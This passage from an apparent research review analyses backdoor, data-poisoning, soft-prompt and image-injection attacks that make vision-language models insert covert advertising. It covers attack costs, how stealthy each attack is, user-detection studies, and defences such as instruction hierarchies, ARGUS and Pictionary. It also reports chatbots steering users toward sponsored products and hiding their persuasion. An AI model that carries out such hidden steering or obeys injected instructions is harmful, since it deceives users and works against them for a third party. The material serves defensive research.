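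| Model | Subject | No attack | System prompt | Soft prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | Food | 46% | 41% | 49% | 82% | 82% |
| InternVL3 | Cars | 44% | 37% | 54% | 88% | 89% |
| InternVL3 | Animals | 41% | 34% | 53% | 90% | 90% |
| SmolVLM2 | Food | 44% | 42% | 48% | 81% | 80% |
| SmolVLM2 | Cars | 47% | 44% | 46% | 90% | 90% |
| SmolVLM2 | Animals | 43% | 41% | 48% | 88% | 88% |
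| Qwen3-VL | Food | 64% | 50% | 53% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL | Cars | 59% | 45% | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL | Animals | 60% | 45% | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the attacks reduce accuracy less as the attacker's access increases. But they use different baselines, comparing the system-prompt and soft-prompt attacks with the unmodified model, and the poisoned weights with a model fine-tuned on clean data.

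The fine-tuning experiment appropriately compares poisoned training with clean training. The results were within three percentage points of each other, so the slogan itself barely reduced performance. A developer who evaluated the two models on accuracy alone would have no reason to suspect either.

The soft prompts have no equivalent baseline. InternVL3's accuracy on animals rose from 41% to 53% with the malicious soft prompt, presumably because the vectors also steered it toward the kind of answer the test required. A soft prompt trained on clean data might have raised accuracy further, so the advertising could have reduced accuracy by an amount this comparison can't measure.

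Qwen3-VL is the only model on which all three attacks worked to some degree, so their effects can be compared against the same baseline, the unmodified model. The system prompt lowered accuracy by 14 or 15 points, the soft prompt by 9 to 11, and fine-tuning by 3 to 6, which is consistent with the researchers' ranking. They attribute the loss from fine-tuning to a format mismatch, since the model had learned to reason at length and the new training answers were brief. Clean fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on food and animals.

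The very high accuracy of the two small models after fine-tuning may be inflated. InternVL3 rose from 46% to 82% on food and from 41% to 90% on animals after training on 3,200 examples. The data contain two versions of each original question, with the same picture. If one version could be in the training set and the other in the test set, part of the gain would be memorisation, and the 82% would be a poor measure of how well InternVL3 answers new questions. The comparison between clean and poisoned fine-tuning would still be valid, because the clean model would have benefited equally.

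A system prompt can lower performance by less than 14 points. Qwen3-VL lost only 3 or 4 points when the short instruction came after the question, although it then added the slogan to about a third of the untriggered answers about food. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting chatbots to serve advertisements lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Qwen3-VL's 14-point loss may come from the long list of rules rather than from advertising itself.

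### Signs that exposed the system prompts

Some failures would have revealed the attack to anyone who read the answers. In one case, the attacker's instruction came after a user's question about what job the owner of a desk had, and SmolVLM2 replied with the instruction word for word, including the slogan and the condition for using it. This is worse for the attacker than a misplaced advertisement, which a user might take for a fault or ordinary marketing.

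Qwen3-VL's reasoning exposed the planted rule. Before recommending fruit that is high in vitamins, the model wrote that the picture showed food, that the user wanted a recommendation and that both "triggers" were therefore present. The long version of the prompt told it not to reveal the rules, but they still appeared in its reasoning. Users would see this in an application that displays the reasoning. If the application hides it, the operator would still have a record, which is useful if an intruder or a rogue employee wrote the prompt, but an operator who planted the rule would keep that record private.

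The reasoning also shows how one stray slogan arose. A user uploaded a fuzzy television picture and asked for a television with a clearer image. Qwen3-VL's reasoning reported food logos and a mention of a cooking programme, and classified the subject as food. The model then gave a sensible answer about LED and OLED screens but ended it with the food slogan. The rule seems to have biased the model towards finding a reason to apply it.

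Fine-tuning should leave less evidence of this kind. GPT-4o wrote the training answers as a brief description of the picture followed by the reply, without mentioning triggers or rules. This is an inference from the training data, because Yao and colleagues give no examples of a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL's reasoning.

### How much poisoned data fine-tuning needs

To find out how few triggered examples would be enough, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3 on food with progressively fewer of them:

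| Triggered examples | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0% | 61% | 100% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 66% | 98% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.9% | 86% | 99% | 0.92 |
| 200 | 7.6% | 88% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 400 | 14.1% | 94% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 756 | 23.6% | 97% | 98% | 0.97 |

With 25 examples, the model missed many opportunities to advertise but didn't advertise in the wrong place. An attacker who can contribute only a little data therefore gets a weaker attack that is no easier to detect.

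The number of triggered examples and their share of the data rise together in this table, because the researchers kept about 2,444 clean examples in every set. A second test helps separate the two. Training on a quarter of the full set, or about 189 triggered examples and 611 clean ones, gave an F1 score of 0.95. Training on 200 triggered examples and about 2,444 clean ones gave 0.94. Recall fell from 94% to 88% with the extra clean data, so that data had a small effect. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

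A large public dataset would contain examples that pair a request for a food recommendation with a normal answer. The clean examples in both tests included none, so neither test shows how much such examples would weaken the attack.

The size of the training set affected accuracy far more than how reliably the slogan appeared. InternVL3 answered 82% of the questions correctly when trained on the full set, but only 52% when trained on a quarter of it. An attacker with little data can therefore insert the advertisement reliably, but the model may answer many questions incorrectly.

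Doubling or quadrupling the size of the smallest LoRA adapter raised the attack's F1 score on food only from 0.95 to 0.96. The 32-vector soft prompt also scored 0.95, and ordinary fine-tuning, which changed 322 million parameters (15% of the model), scored only slightly higher. Access to the weights therefore adds almost nothing to the F1 score on an easy subject like food. It matters more on a hard one like cars, where InternVL3 scored 0.60 with the soft prompt and 0.87 with fine-tuning.

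Yao and colleagues also tried to strengthen the attack by training the model to pay more attention to the subject and the request when it writes the slogan, an idea similar to the attention constraints in Yin and colleagues' BadMLLM. At six proportions of poisoned training data, this training changed the F1 score by between −3 and +4 points out of 100, with no clear pattern, so Yao and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

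One model can carry several advertisements. When the researchers trained each model on two or three subjects at once, with a different slogan for each, F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.96, even though a slogan for the wrong subject counted as a failure. They report little interference between the subjects, which is true of the slogans but not of accuracy. InternVL3's accuracy was 43% with two subjects and 47% with three, about half of what it achieved after training on any one of them. SmolVLM2's accuracy fell to 54% and 57%. Without models trained on the same mixtures of clean data, we can't tell whether the advertisements caused the drop.

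### Does the model recognise a request or a word?

The attack is meant to respond to what the user wants, but Yao and colleagues accepted a rewritten question into the training data only if it contained "recommend", "recommendation", "suggest" or a common misspelling of one of them. A model could therefore fit the data by detecting those words.

The test questions came from the same process as the training questions, so high scores on them don't show whether the model learned to recognize when a user wants a recommendation or only to react to certain words, such as "suggested". If it learned the words, the attack would miss many real opportunities, such as a user who photographs a plate of sushi and asks "Where should I go for dinner?" A tester could also set it off with a question that has nothing to do with shopping, such as "Who suggested this recipe?"

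The same weakness affects a test on new pictures. The researchers took 1,000 images from each of three other datasets, which contain photos of dishes, street scenes and animals. They used the same process to write questions about these images, half of them meant to trigger the advertisement. InternVL3 and SmolVLM2 scored at least 0.99 on all three datasets, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models recognise the subject in unfamiliar images. But all the pictures in the food dataset show food and all those in the animal dataset show animals, so a model that ignored the picture and advertised whenever the question contained the word "recommend" would also have scored close to 1 on both.

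Better evidence that the subject matters comes from a test on InternVL3 that varied where the food appeared. The researchers used 200 questions for each condition:

| Where food appears | Recommendation requested? | Answers with the slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text | Yes | 98% |
| Text only | Yes | 87% |
| Picture only | Yes | 76% |
| Nowhere | Yes | 2% |
| Nowhere | No | 0% |

The drop from 98% to 2% when food is absent shows that the model doesn't respond to "recommend" alone. Words about food worked better than pictures of it, which matches the dominance of text triggers in *BackdoorVLM*. Here, though, the picture alone was enough in three cases out of four.

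The table has no row for food without a request, such as a photo of sushi with the question "What fish is this?", but the main test set includes such questions. InternVL3 added the slogan to its answers for only about 4 of the 612 untriggered questions, so it must have left the slogan out for nearly all such food questions. It is unknown how the model would handle requests and near misses that are worded differently.

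### Larger models and sponsored advice

None of the three models has more than 8 billion parameters. Research on sponsored recommendations from text chatbots doesn't support the simple rule that better instruction-following makes a model more vulnerable. Under that rule, the largest commercial models would be the easiest to steer with a system prompt.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to them. Users could choose a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Larger models recommended the sponsored flight less often than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, and to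 a lesser extent in the GPT family, but more often in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models, including close relatives of the Qwen3-VL model that had followed the advertising rule so well. The non-reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose the sponsored flight in 29% of cases. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did so in 81%, compared with 73% for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and 48% for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model.

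These experiments measure willingness as well as ability. A large model that recommends the cheap flight has understood the system prompt but declines to favor the sponsor. Favoring the sponsor would also cost the user hundreds of dollars, while adding a slogan after a correct answer costs the user nothing directly, so a model that refuses to do the first might still do the second.

In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the system prompt encouraged the model to promote study services where the user would benefit, and the user then asked for help with a maths problem. This test is more like the slogan task, because the model could solve the problem unaided and any promotion was an addition to its answer. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-4o mentioned a sponsor in 4% of its answers, the non-reasoning Qwen3-VL in 29% and Qwen3.5 in 98%. Model size was again a poor guide to how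 often a model advertised. One of IBM's smallest models did so in 1% of its answers, while two of Google's Gemma models, one small and one with 27 billion parameters, did so every time.

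## What the attacks cost and whether users notice

Yao and colleagues compared how reliably the three methods place a slogan and how much they reduce accuracy. An attacker choosing between them would also consider the expense, the number of people each method reaches and the risk that somebody notices. The computing is cheap in every case for which researchers have published figures, but researchers know much less about whether people notice.

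### Computing time and its price

Zhang and colleagues report that training and evaluating one altered image took about 1 hour for InstructBLIP and 3.5 hours for MiniGPT-4 on one graphics processor (GPU), and 1.5 hours for LLaVA on two.

In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report how long it takes to set up a backdoor whose message the attacker can change later. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 on images with a small picture pasted into one corner and captions that described only that picture. The model learned to describe whatever appeared in that corner. To plant a new message, the attacker finds or generates a picture of it, and software computes a trigger, which is faint noise that produces similar features in an image encoder. Training the model with a LoRA adapter took about 20 minutes. Making one trigger took 320 seconds when the software optimised it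 on 80 photos and 1,600 seconds with 400.

The table assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. Rental prices vary by card and provider, so readers can scale the last column to a different price. Lin and colleagues do not say how many GPUs each run used, so their rows assume one GPU per run.

| Task | Reported time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image, InstructBLIP | 1 hour on one GPU | 1 | $2.00 |
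| Trained image, LLaVA | 1.5 hours on two GPUs | 3 | $6.00 |
| Trained image, MiniGPT-4 | 3.5 hours on one GPU | 3.5 | $7.00 |
| Backdoor training, LLaVA-1.6 | 20 minutes | 0.33 | $0.67 |
| One trigger, 80 photos | 320 seconds | 0.09 | $0.18 |
| One trigger, 400 photos | 1,600 seconds | 0.44 | $0.89 |

Even if Lin and colleagues used eight GPUs for the training, it would have cost only about $5. The longer optimisation seems worth the extra 71 cents because it raised the success rate from 65% to 81% in a test of a single trigger on new photos.

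Research costs more than a single attack because researchers have to repeat the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 photos with 12 aims on three models, which took 540 trained images and 1,350 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Yao and colleagues report using four consumer GPUs and one data-centre GPU, but don't give their training times. Running all five for a day would cost $240. The team also paid for GPT-4o to prepare the data. If each call cost one cent, two calls for each of the 4,000 examples on one subject would add $80.

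Written instructions need no training, but they are not always the cheapest choice. A line in a system prompt adds only a few tokens to each request, while the automated search by Chen and colleagues sent up to 1,600 queries to the target model for each image. At a cent per query, 1,600 queries would cost $16, more than twice the price of the most expensive trained image in the table, and running the models that wrote and judged the variants would cost extra.

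### Access, skill and reach

A day of an engineer's time would probably cost more than anything listed in that table, but the work takes less skill than it used to. Zhang and colleagues and Schlarmann and Hein have published their code. Yao and colleagues released their training scripts and poisoned data for one model, but withheld the finished weights and soft prompts.

The harder problem is getting the attack to people.

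| Method | What the attacker needs | Skill | People reached | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Control of an application | Clear writing | Everyone who uses the application | Until someone changes the prompt |
| Lettering in an image | A place to post it | Writing, plus a search against resistant models | People who give the image to a susceptible model | While the image stays in the model's input |
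| Trained image | The weights of the victim's model or a close relative, and a place to post | Running optimisation code | The same | The conversation, sometimes even after the image is gone |
| Soft prompt | Control of a server, or an operator willing to install the vectors | Training, and knowledge of the server software | Everyone whose requests pass through the server | Until the operator removes the vectors |
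| Fine-tuned weights | Developers who adopt the model | Preparing data and training | Users of every application built on it | Until each developer replaces the model |

More GPU time does little to provide the access listed in the second column. It doesn't give an attacker the weights of a closed model or make developers download a poisoned one. Operators of popular assistants already have that access and can sell it openly. According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI's pilot of advertisements in ChatGPT reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

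Distribution also affects how much control an attacker keeps. An operator can rewrite a system prompt at any time, but the supplier of a poisoned model usually can't change the slogan in copies that others have already downloaded. Deleting the model from a sharing site doesn't remove those copies. Lin and colleagues' backdoor lets the attacker choose new messages, but only by getting an altered picture to the user each time. The model then describes a different picture from the one the user sees, which anyone looking at the picture would notice.

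### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants to plant a stock recommendation that appears when users ask about investing. The attacker trains 20 images at $6 each, tests them on an open model and posts the ones that work. The cost per affected user is:

C ÷ ( V · u · m · t · s )

In this example, the computing cost (C) is $120, and the other values are guesses. If 1 million people see the pictures (V) and 1 in 1,000 of them gives one to an AI assistant (u), that leaves 1,000 people. If 5% of those people use a susceptible model (m), 10% of that 5% ask about stocks in the same conversation (t), and the attack works half the time (s), it affects 2.5 people at a cost of $48 each.

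For a distributed model, suppose the attacker spends the $240 for a day of training, 1,000 developers download the model, and 1 in 100 of them builds a public application with 1,000 users. If 10% of those 10,000 users ask for a recommendation on the chosen subject, and the slogan appears for 90% of those who ask, the attack affects 900 people at about 27 cents each.

The poisoned model looks about 180 times cheaper per person, but nearly all of that difference comes from guesses about distribution. If half of the assistant users in the first example had a susceptible model instead of 5%, the price would fall from $48 to $4.80. If no developer adopted the poisoned model, the attacker would spend $240 and reach no one. Halving GPU prices would only halve each result, whereas the number of people reached could plausibly vary a thousandfold.

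### What users and inspectors can see

Researchers use "stealthy" for at least three properties: the input looks normal to the user who supplies it, the answer looks normal to the user who reads it, and the model passes inspection by the developer who installs it. An attack may have one of these properties without the others.

| Method | Does the input look normal? | Does the answer look normal? | Does the model pass inspection? |
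|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | To users, yes; the operator can read the instruction | It can, if the model applies the rule well | Yes, because its weights are unchanged |
| Lettering in an image | Only if it is faint, which weakens the attack on resistant models | It can, if the request fits the user's question | Yes |
| Trained image | Probably, if the changes are small | Often on topic, but sometimes bizarre or blunt | Yes |
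| Soft prompt | To users, yes; the operator sees unreadable vectors | A correct answer can precede the slogan | The weights pass, but the vectors are an extra file to explain |
| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, if the trigger is an ordinary subject | A correct answer can precede the slogan | It passes accuracy tests, but not a direct test of the trigger |

The evidence on how trained images look to people is thin. Schlarmann and Hein call their changes imperceptible, but their human check covered only the model's replies. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) tested the appearance of an attack that leaves the user's photo intact and puts a trained picture frame around it. Fifteen volunteers saw pairs of images and chose which looked more suspicious. They picked the trained frame over the same frame before training in 60% of 60 questions, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95%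 confidence interval runs from 43% to 77%, so the trained frames could be indistinguishable from untrained ones or fairly easy to spot. Images from four earlier attacks looked more suspicious than an untrained frame in 75% to 94% of questions, but each figure comes from only 15 or 16 answers.

The volunteers knew to look for something suspicious, which probably made them more alert than someone scrolling through social media. On the other hand, the study didn't compare framed photos with unframed ones, and a person who uploads a holiday picture might wonder why it has a border.

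A developer who tests only accuracy would not detect Yao and colleagues' poisoned models, or Lin and colleagues' poisoned LLaVA, which scored 60.5 on a standard set of image questions, against 60.2 for the clean model. A developer who reads the answers is more likely to notice the attack. If one test question in 100 meets the trigger and the model adds its slogan to 97% of those and to no others, the chance that 100 questions produce no slogan is (1 − 0.0097)¹⁰⁰, or about 38%. With 500 questions, it is below 1%. But benchmark software often checks only whether the answer is right, so the slogan could appear several times without anyone seeing it.

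### Do people notice a steered answer?

None of the VLM attacks described so far was tested on unsuspecting users. Zhang and colleagues used other models as judges, and Yao and colleagues had no human participants. The four people who checked Schlarmann and Hein's conversations were told which message to look for, so their perfect agreement with the software doesn't show whether a normal user would become suspicious.

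The best available evidence comes from text chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models' instructions varied.

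Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. "Detection accuracy" is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
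| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Talking to an ordinary chatbot made little difference, but talking to one instructed to persuade changed many choices. The effect did not differ significantly between the five models. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

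When the model hid its intent, 14.6% of participants reported any bias. That may overstate how many noticed the persuasion, because the published figures imply that about 10% also reported bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally. Hidden persuasion therefore raised reports of bias by only about five percentage points, while it raised sponsored choices by 14.

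Open persuasion, however, raised sponsored choices by 34 points over the neutral chatbot, more than twice the increase from hidden persuasion. The two versions ran a few weeks apart with different participants, so the exact size of the difference is less certain.

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by 1 point in the search condition. Most people who had chosen the book over the dollar still chose it after learning how the model had promoted it.

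People chose the sponsored books most often when the model added reservations about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. The transcripts therefore suggest why the persuasion worked, but the evidence is correlational because the models chose their own tactics. The pattern still matters for attacks on VLMs, because a slogan added after a correct answer leaves the rest of the advice unchanged and so may change fewer choices than quietly talking down the alternatives. The models also rarely invented facts about the books, which makes their persuasion harder to catch than an invented product such as the Apple iCar.

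An earlier experiment, closer to the slogan attack, put advertisements inside answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, another version of *Ads that Talk Back*, gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. People generally saw that the answers mentioned products but did not necessarily regard this as advertising. They rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none, but called the practice manipulative once they learned about it. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) cites earlier research in which people also had difficulty spotting advertisements written into generated search results.

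A user can thus see a brand name without suspecting anything, and by 2026 even a user who recognises an advertisement may not suspect an attack. Google began to show advertisements in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI started its pilot of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Someone who finds a slogan under a restaurant tip may assume that the app's owner put it there, which helps an unauthorised advertiser nearly as much as going unnoticed.

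Slanted output can also shift users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards. A slanted description of a photo might have a weaker effect, because reading an answer involves a person less than writing a post with an assistant does.

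### From text to questions about pictures

None of the experiments on steered answers had people ask about an image. Bissenali and colleagues used images, but asked only how they looked.

The results apply best to an operator who writes a system prompt for a strong commercial model, because Salvi and colleagues' chatbots were set up that way. A model that is shown a photo of sushi and asked to recommend a restaurant gives the same kind of written advice as one asked to recommend a novel, so many people would probably miss hidden promotion there too, although nobody has measured how many.

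The photo could make steering easier or harder to detect. Users can check a description against the photo, but the photo doesn't show whether a recommended restaurant is good. If an answer gets every visible detail right, users might be more likely to trust the part they can't check. Settling this would require a study in which people upload their own photos to both a clean and a steered assistant.

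The text experiments are weaker evidence about trained images and poisoned weights, because their steered answers were better. Salvi and colleagues used some of the strongest models of early 2026, which could adapt their arguments to each reader. Most of the attacks on images and weights used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and produced a fixed slogan, a sudden stock tip or a strange political claim. People might notice such answers much more often than they noticed the book recommendations. People also have little reason to be careful when choosing a book that costs less than $10, and they might question advice about a car or a share purchase more closely.

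## Defences against injected instructions and altered images

People often fail to notice when an answer has been steered, so most of the protection has to come from the companies that build and run VLMs. Some defences protect against written instructions and others against altered pixels, but hardly any protect against both.

Attackers who know how a defence works often defeat it, so a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that the defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) includes tests of two defences that only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted passages with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and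 human testers found 265 working attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. It compared an unprotected language model to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and a model can learn something similar.

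Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking that OpenAI uses. The provider's own system message comes first, followed by the message of the developer who builds an application, then the user's message, and finally the output of tools such as web search. What most people call an operator's system prompt is the developer message in this scheme. Let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy source i, and Bᵢ the set of replies still acceptable after considering the sources down to i:

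Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any reply satisfies both
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Under this rule, the model ignores an instruction only if it conflicts with instructions ranked above it, which makes covert steering possible. If text on a web page instructs the model to end its answer with a restaurant's name, the model can do so and still follow the user's request, so on a literal reading of the rule it should obey both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules this out in principle by giving text in images no authority of its own, but *IH-Challenge* trains models mainly on conflicting instructions.

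Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks that a program can grade. In one, a high-ranking message requires the answer to contain the word "kiwi". An attacking model without safety guardrails then writes a lower-ranking message to make the target model break the rule, and tests and revises it. The target model earns a reward if its answer follows the higher-ranking message. As the target model improves, the attacking model has to find better attacks.

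The researchers trained GPT-5 mini in this way and paid 127 people to attack it. Participants could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and those who succeeded at a task usually shared a bounty of $510.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model checking the replies | 43 | 7.1% |

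This is good evidence, because the attackers could adapt. But the tasks were the same types as in training and tested exact rules instead of slanted advice. When the researchers trained another model specifically to attack the improved one, the attacking model's success rate started low and kept rising, though more slowly when a second model checked the replies.

The training slightly reduced performance in normal use. Scores on science and maths tests hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, to discourage needless refusals. Without these, the helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

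Ranking sources only works if the software labels each one correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training leads models to give more weight to anything under a privileged label, including text an attacker has put there. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft's researchers found on other companies' websites exploited this by sending a company's instructions as the user's own message. An uploaded photo also arrives as part of the user's message, even though a stranger may have made it.

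Attackers can forge labels made of ordinary text. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes an alternative in which the software marks each token's rank by adding a learned vector to its embedding. Someone who writes a web page can't add that vector, so the label is harder to forge. The model must still learn to respect the label, and may not always obey it.

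### Using another model as a detector

An operator can also check inputs before the main model processes them. In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) do this by prompting an existing VLM to act as a security researcher. The prompt includes two harmless examples and two attacks, and the model classifies each new input as benign, suspicious or malicious. Li and Li count "suspicious" as an alarm. Their method needs no training and works with closed models.

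They tested it on 330 texts and 3,072 images:

| Detector | Malicious texts found | False alarms, texts | Malicious images found | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85.7% | 25% | 86.3% | 0% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 71.4% | 0% | 96.9% | 0% |

Gemini, the best text detector, would be hard to use because it flags 25% of harmless texts. If 10 of 1,000 texts contained an injection, it would flag all 10 but also about 248 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

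The image results look much better, but the test was easy. The malicious images came from a benchmark of attacks on web agents, while 1,000 of the 1,072 harmless ones came from a collection of yoga photos. A detector could do well by distinguishing web pages from photos of people exercising. Simple software that extracted text and searched it for suspicious phrases found 88.3% of the malicious images, also with no false alarms. Ordinary screenshots, receipts and posters would have been more informative harmless examples.

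Li and Li used a longer prompt on 500 screenshots whose pixels an attacker had altered to mislead a web agent. They instructed the detector to examine the texture first, then the meaning of the page, and finally whether the two fit together. Gemini flagged 99.8% of the screenshots, up from 66.2% with the standard prompt, and Qwen flagged 67.0%, up from 10.2%. The prompt describes the kind of noise this attack produces, so the results may not carry over to other altered images. The harmless images again came from the collection dominated by yoga photos.

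Li and Li did not test the detector against attackers who knew about it. Because the detector is also a VLM, such attackers could address instructions to it or train an image to fool both it and the main model. The detector also adds a model call to every request, and Li and Li acknowledge that the delay could be a problem for applications that need fast responses.

### Steering the model back to the user

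In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use steering vectors for defence, though these can also push a model towards an attacker's aim. They wrote an instruction in black on a white strip, attached it to one side of a picture and asked an unrelated question. They recorded the model's activations with an answer to the user's question and with an answer to the planted instruction. A simple classifier could tell the two sets of activations apart with almost 100% accuracy at most layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL.

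The classifier computes w · h + b from the activations h. The result is positive if the model is following the planted instruction. ARGUS then changes the activations:

h′ = h − α · w, with α = max( 0, ( w · h + b + τ ) ÷ ‖w‖² )

This moves them just far enough to reach a safety margin τ on the user's side, and leaves them unchanged if they are already there. ARGUS uses a fixed strength for the first token and this formula for the rest. A stronger push would stop more attacks but also damage the answer. The researchers found several independent directions that separated the two behaviours, so they searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers.

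Steering is the middle of three steps. An earlier layer checks whether the input contains an injection, so clean pictures pass through unchanged. A later layer checks whether the steering worked, and if it didn't, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. Without this later check, 4.3% of injections succeeded instead of 0.1%.

The table compares ARGUS with other defences on 1,000 pictures.

| Defence | Planted instruction carried out | Correct answers, with injection | Correct answers, clean picture | Added time |
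|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | None |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| Written order to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 ms |
| Heavy random noise on the picture | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Editing model that removes the text | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| Training the model to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | None |
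| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image made the attack more successful. Lu and colleagues suspect that this drew the model's attention to those instructions. Removing the text protected the model slightly better than ARGUS but took about 13 seconds per image.

ARGUS requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't install it. The test also used a simple attack, in which every planted instruction told the model to disregard its other instructions and print a random string. ARGUS was trained on different injections, so it did generalise to some extent, but nobody tried to evade it.

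Covert steering would be harder for the classifier to handle, because it learned to separate answers to the user from answers to the attacker, and a useful restaurant tip that ends with a slogan is both. Lu and colleagues mention advertising as a threat but don't test such mixed answers. An attacker with the model's weights could also train an image so that the classifier labels the activations as an answer to the user, though the researchers assume the attacker lacks that access.

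### Turning untrusted text into an image

Pictionary, the defence that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues published in September 2026, uses their finding that models follow written instructions less readily when the text is shown as an image. It converts every untrusted document, email or web page into an image of black text on a white background before giving it to the model. The system prompt and the user's request remain text. Operators can add this defence to a closed model because it requires no training or access to the weights.

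The researchers tested ten models in two settings. In the first, the model answered questions about a document containing an instruction to use an unrelated tool. The second used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and booking travel, and a tool's output contains the injection. The table shows how often seven fixed injections succeeded. In AgentDojo, a case counts as a success if any of the seven worked.

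| Model | Document as text | Document as image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |
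| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |

The defence never increased the attack success rate. It stopped every document attack on the Claude and GPT models, but about half still worked on the Gemini models.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues then tested it against attackers who could adapt. One program learned short endings that made an injection more effective, and another wrote whole injections and revised them based on the results. Seven experts spent 144 hours on the task, at a cost of about $20,000. Both programs and the experts could develop attacks directly against the images. The researchers collected the attacks that had worked and tried them on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks, counting a case as a success if any attack worked.

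| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
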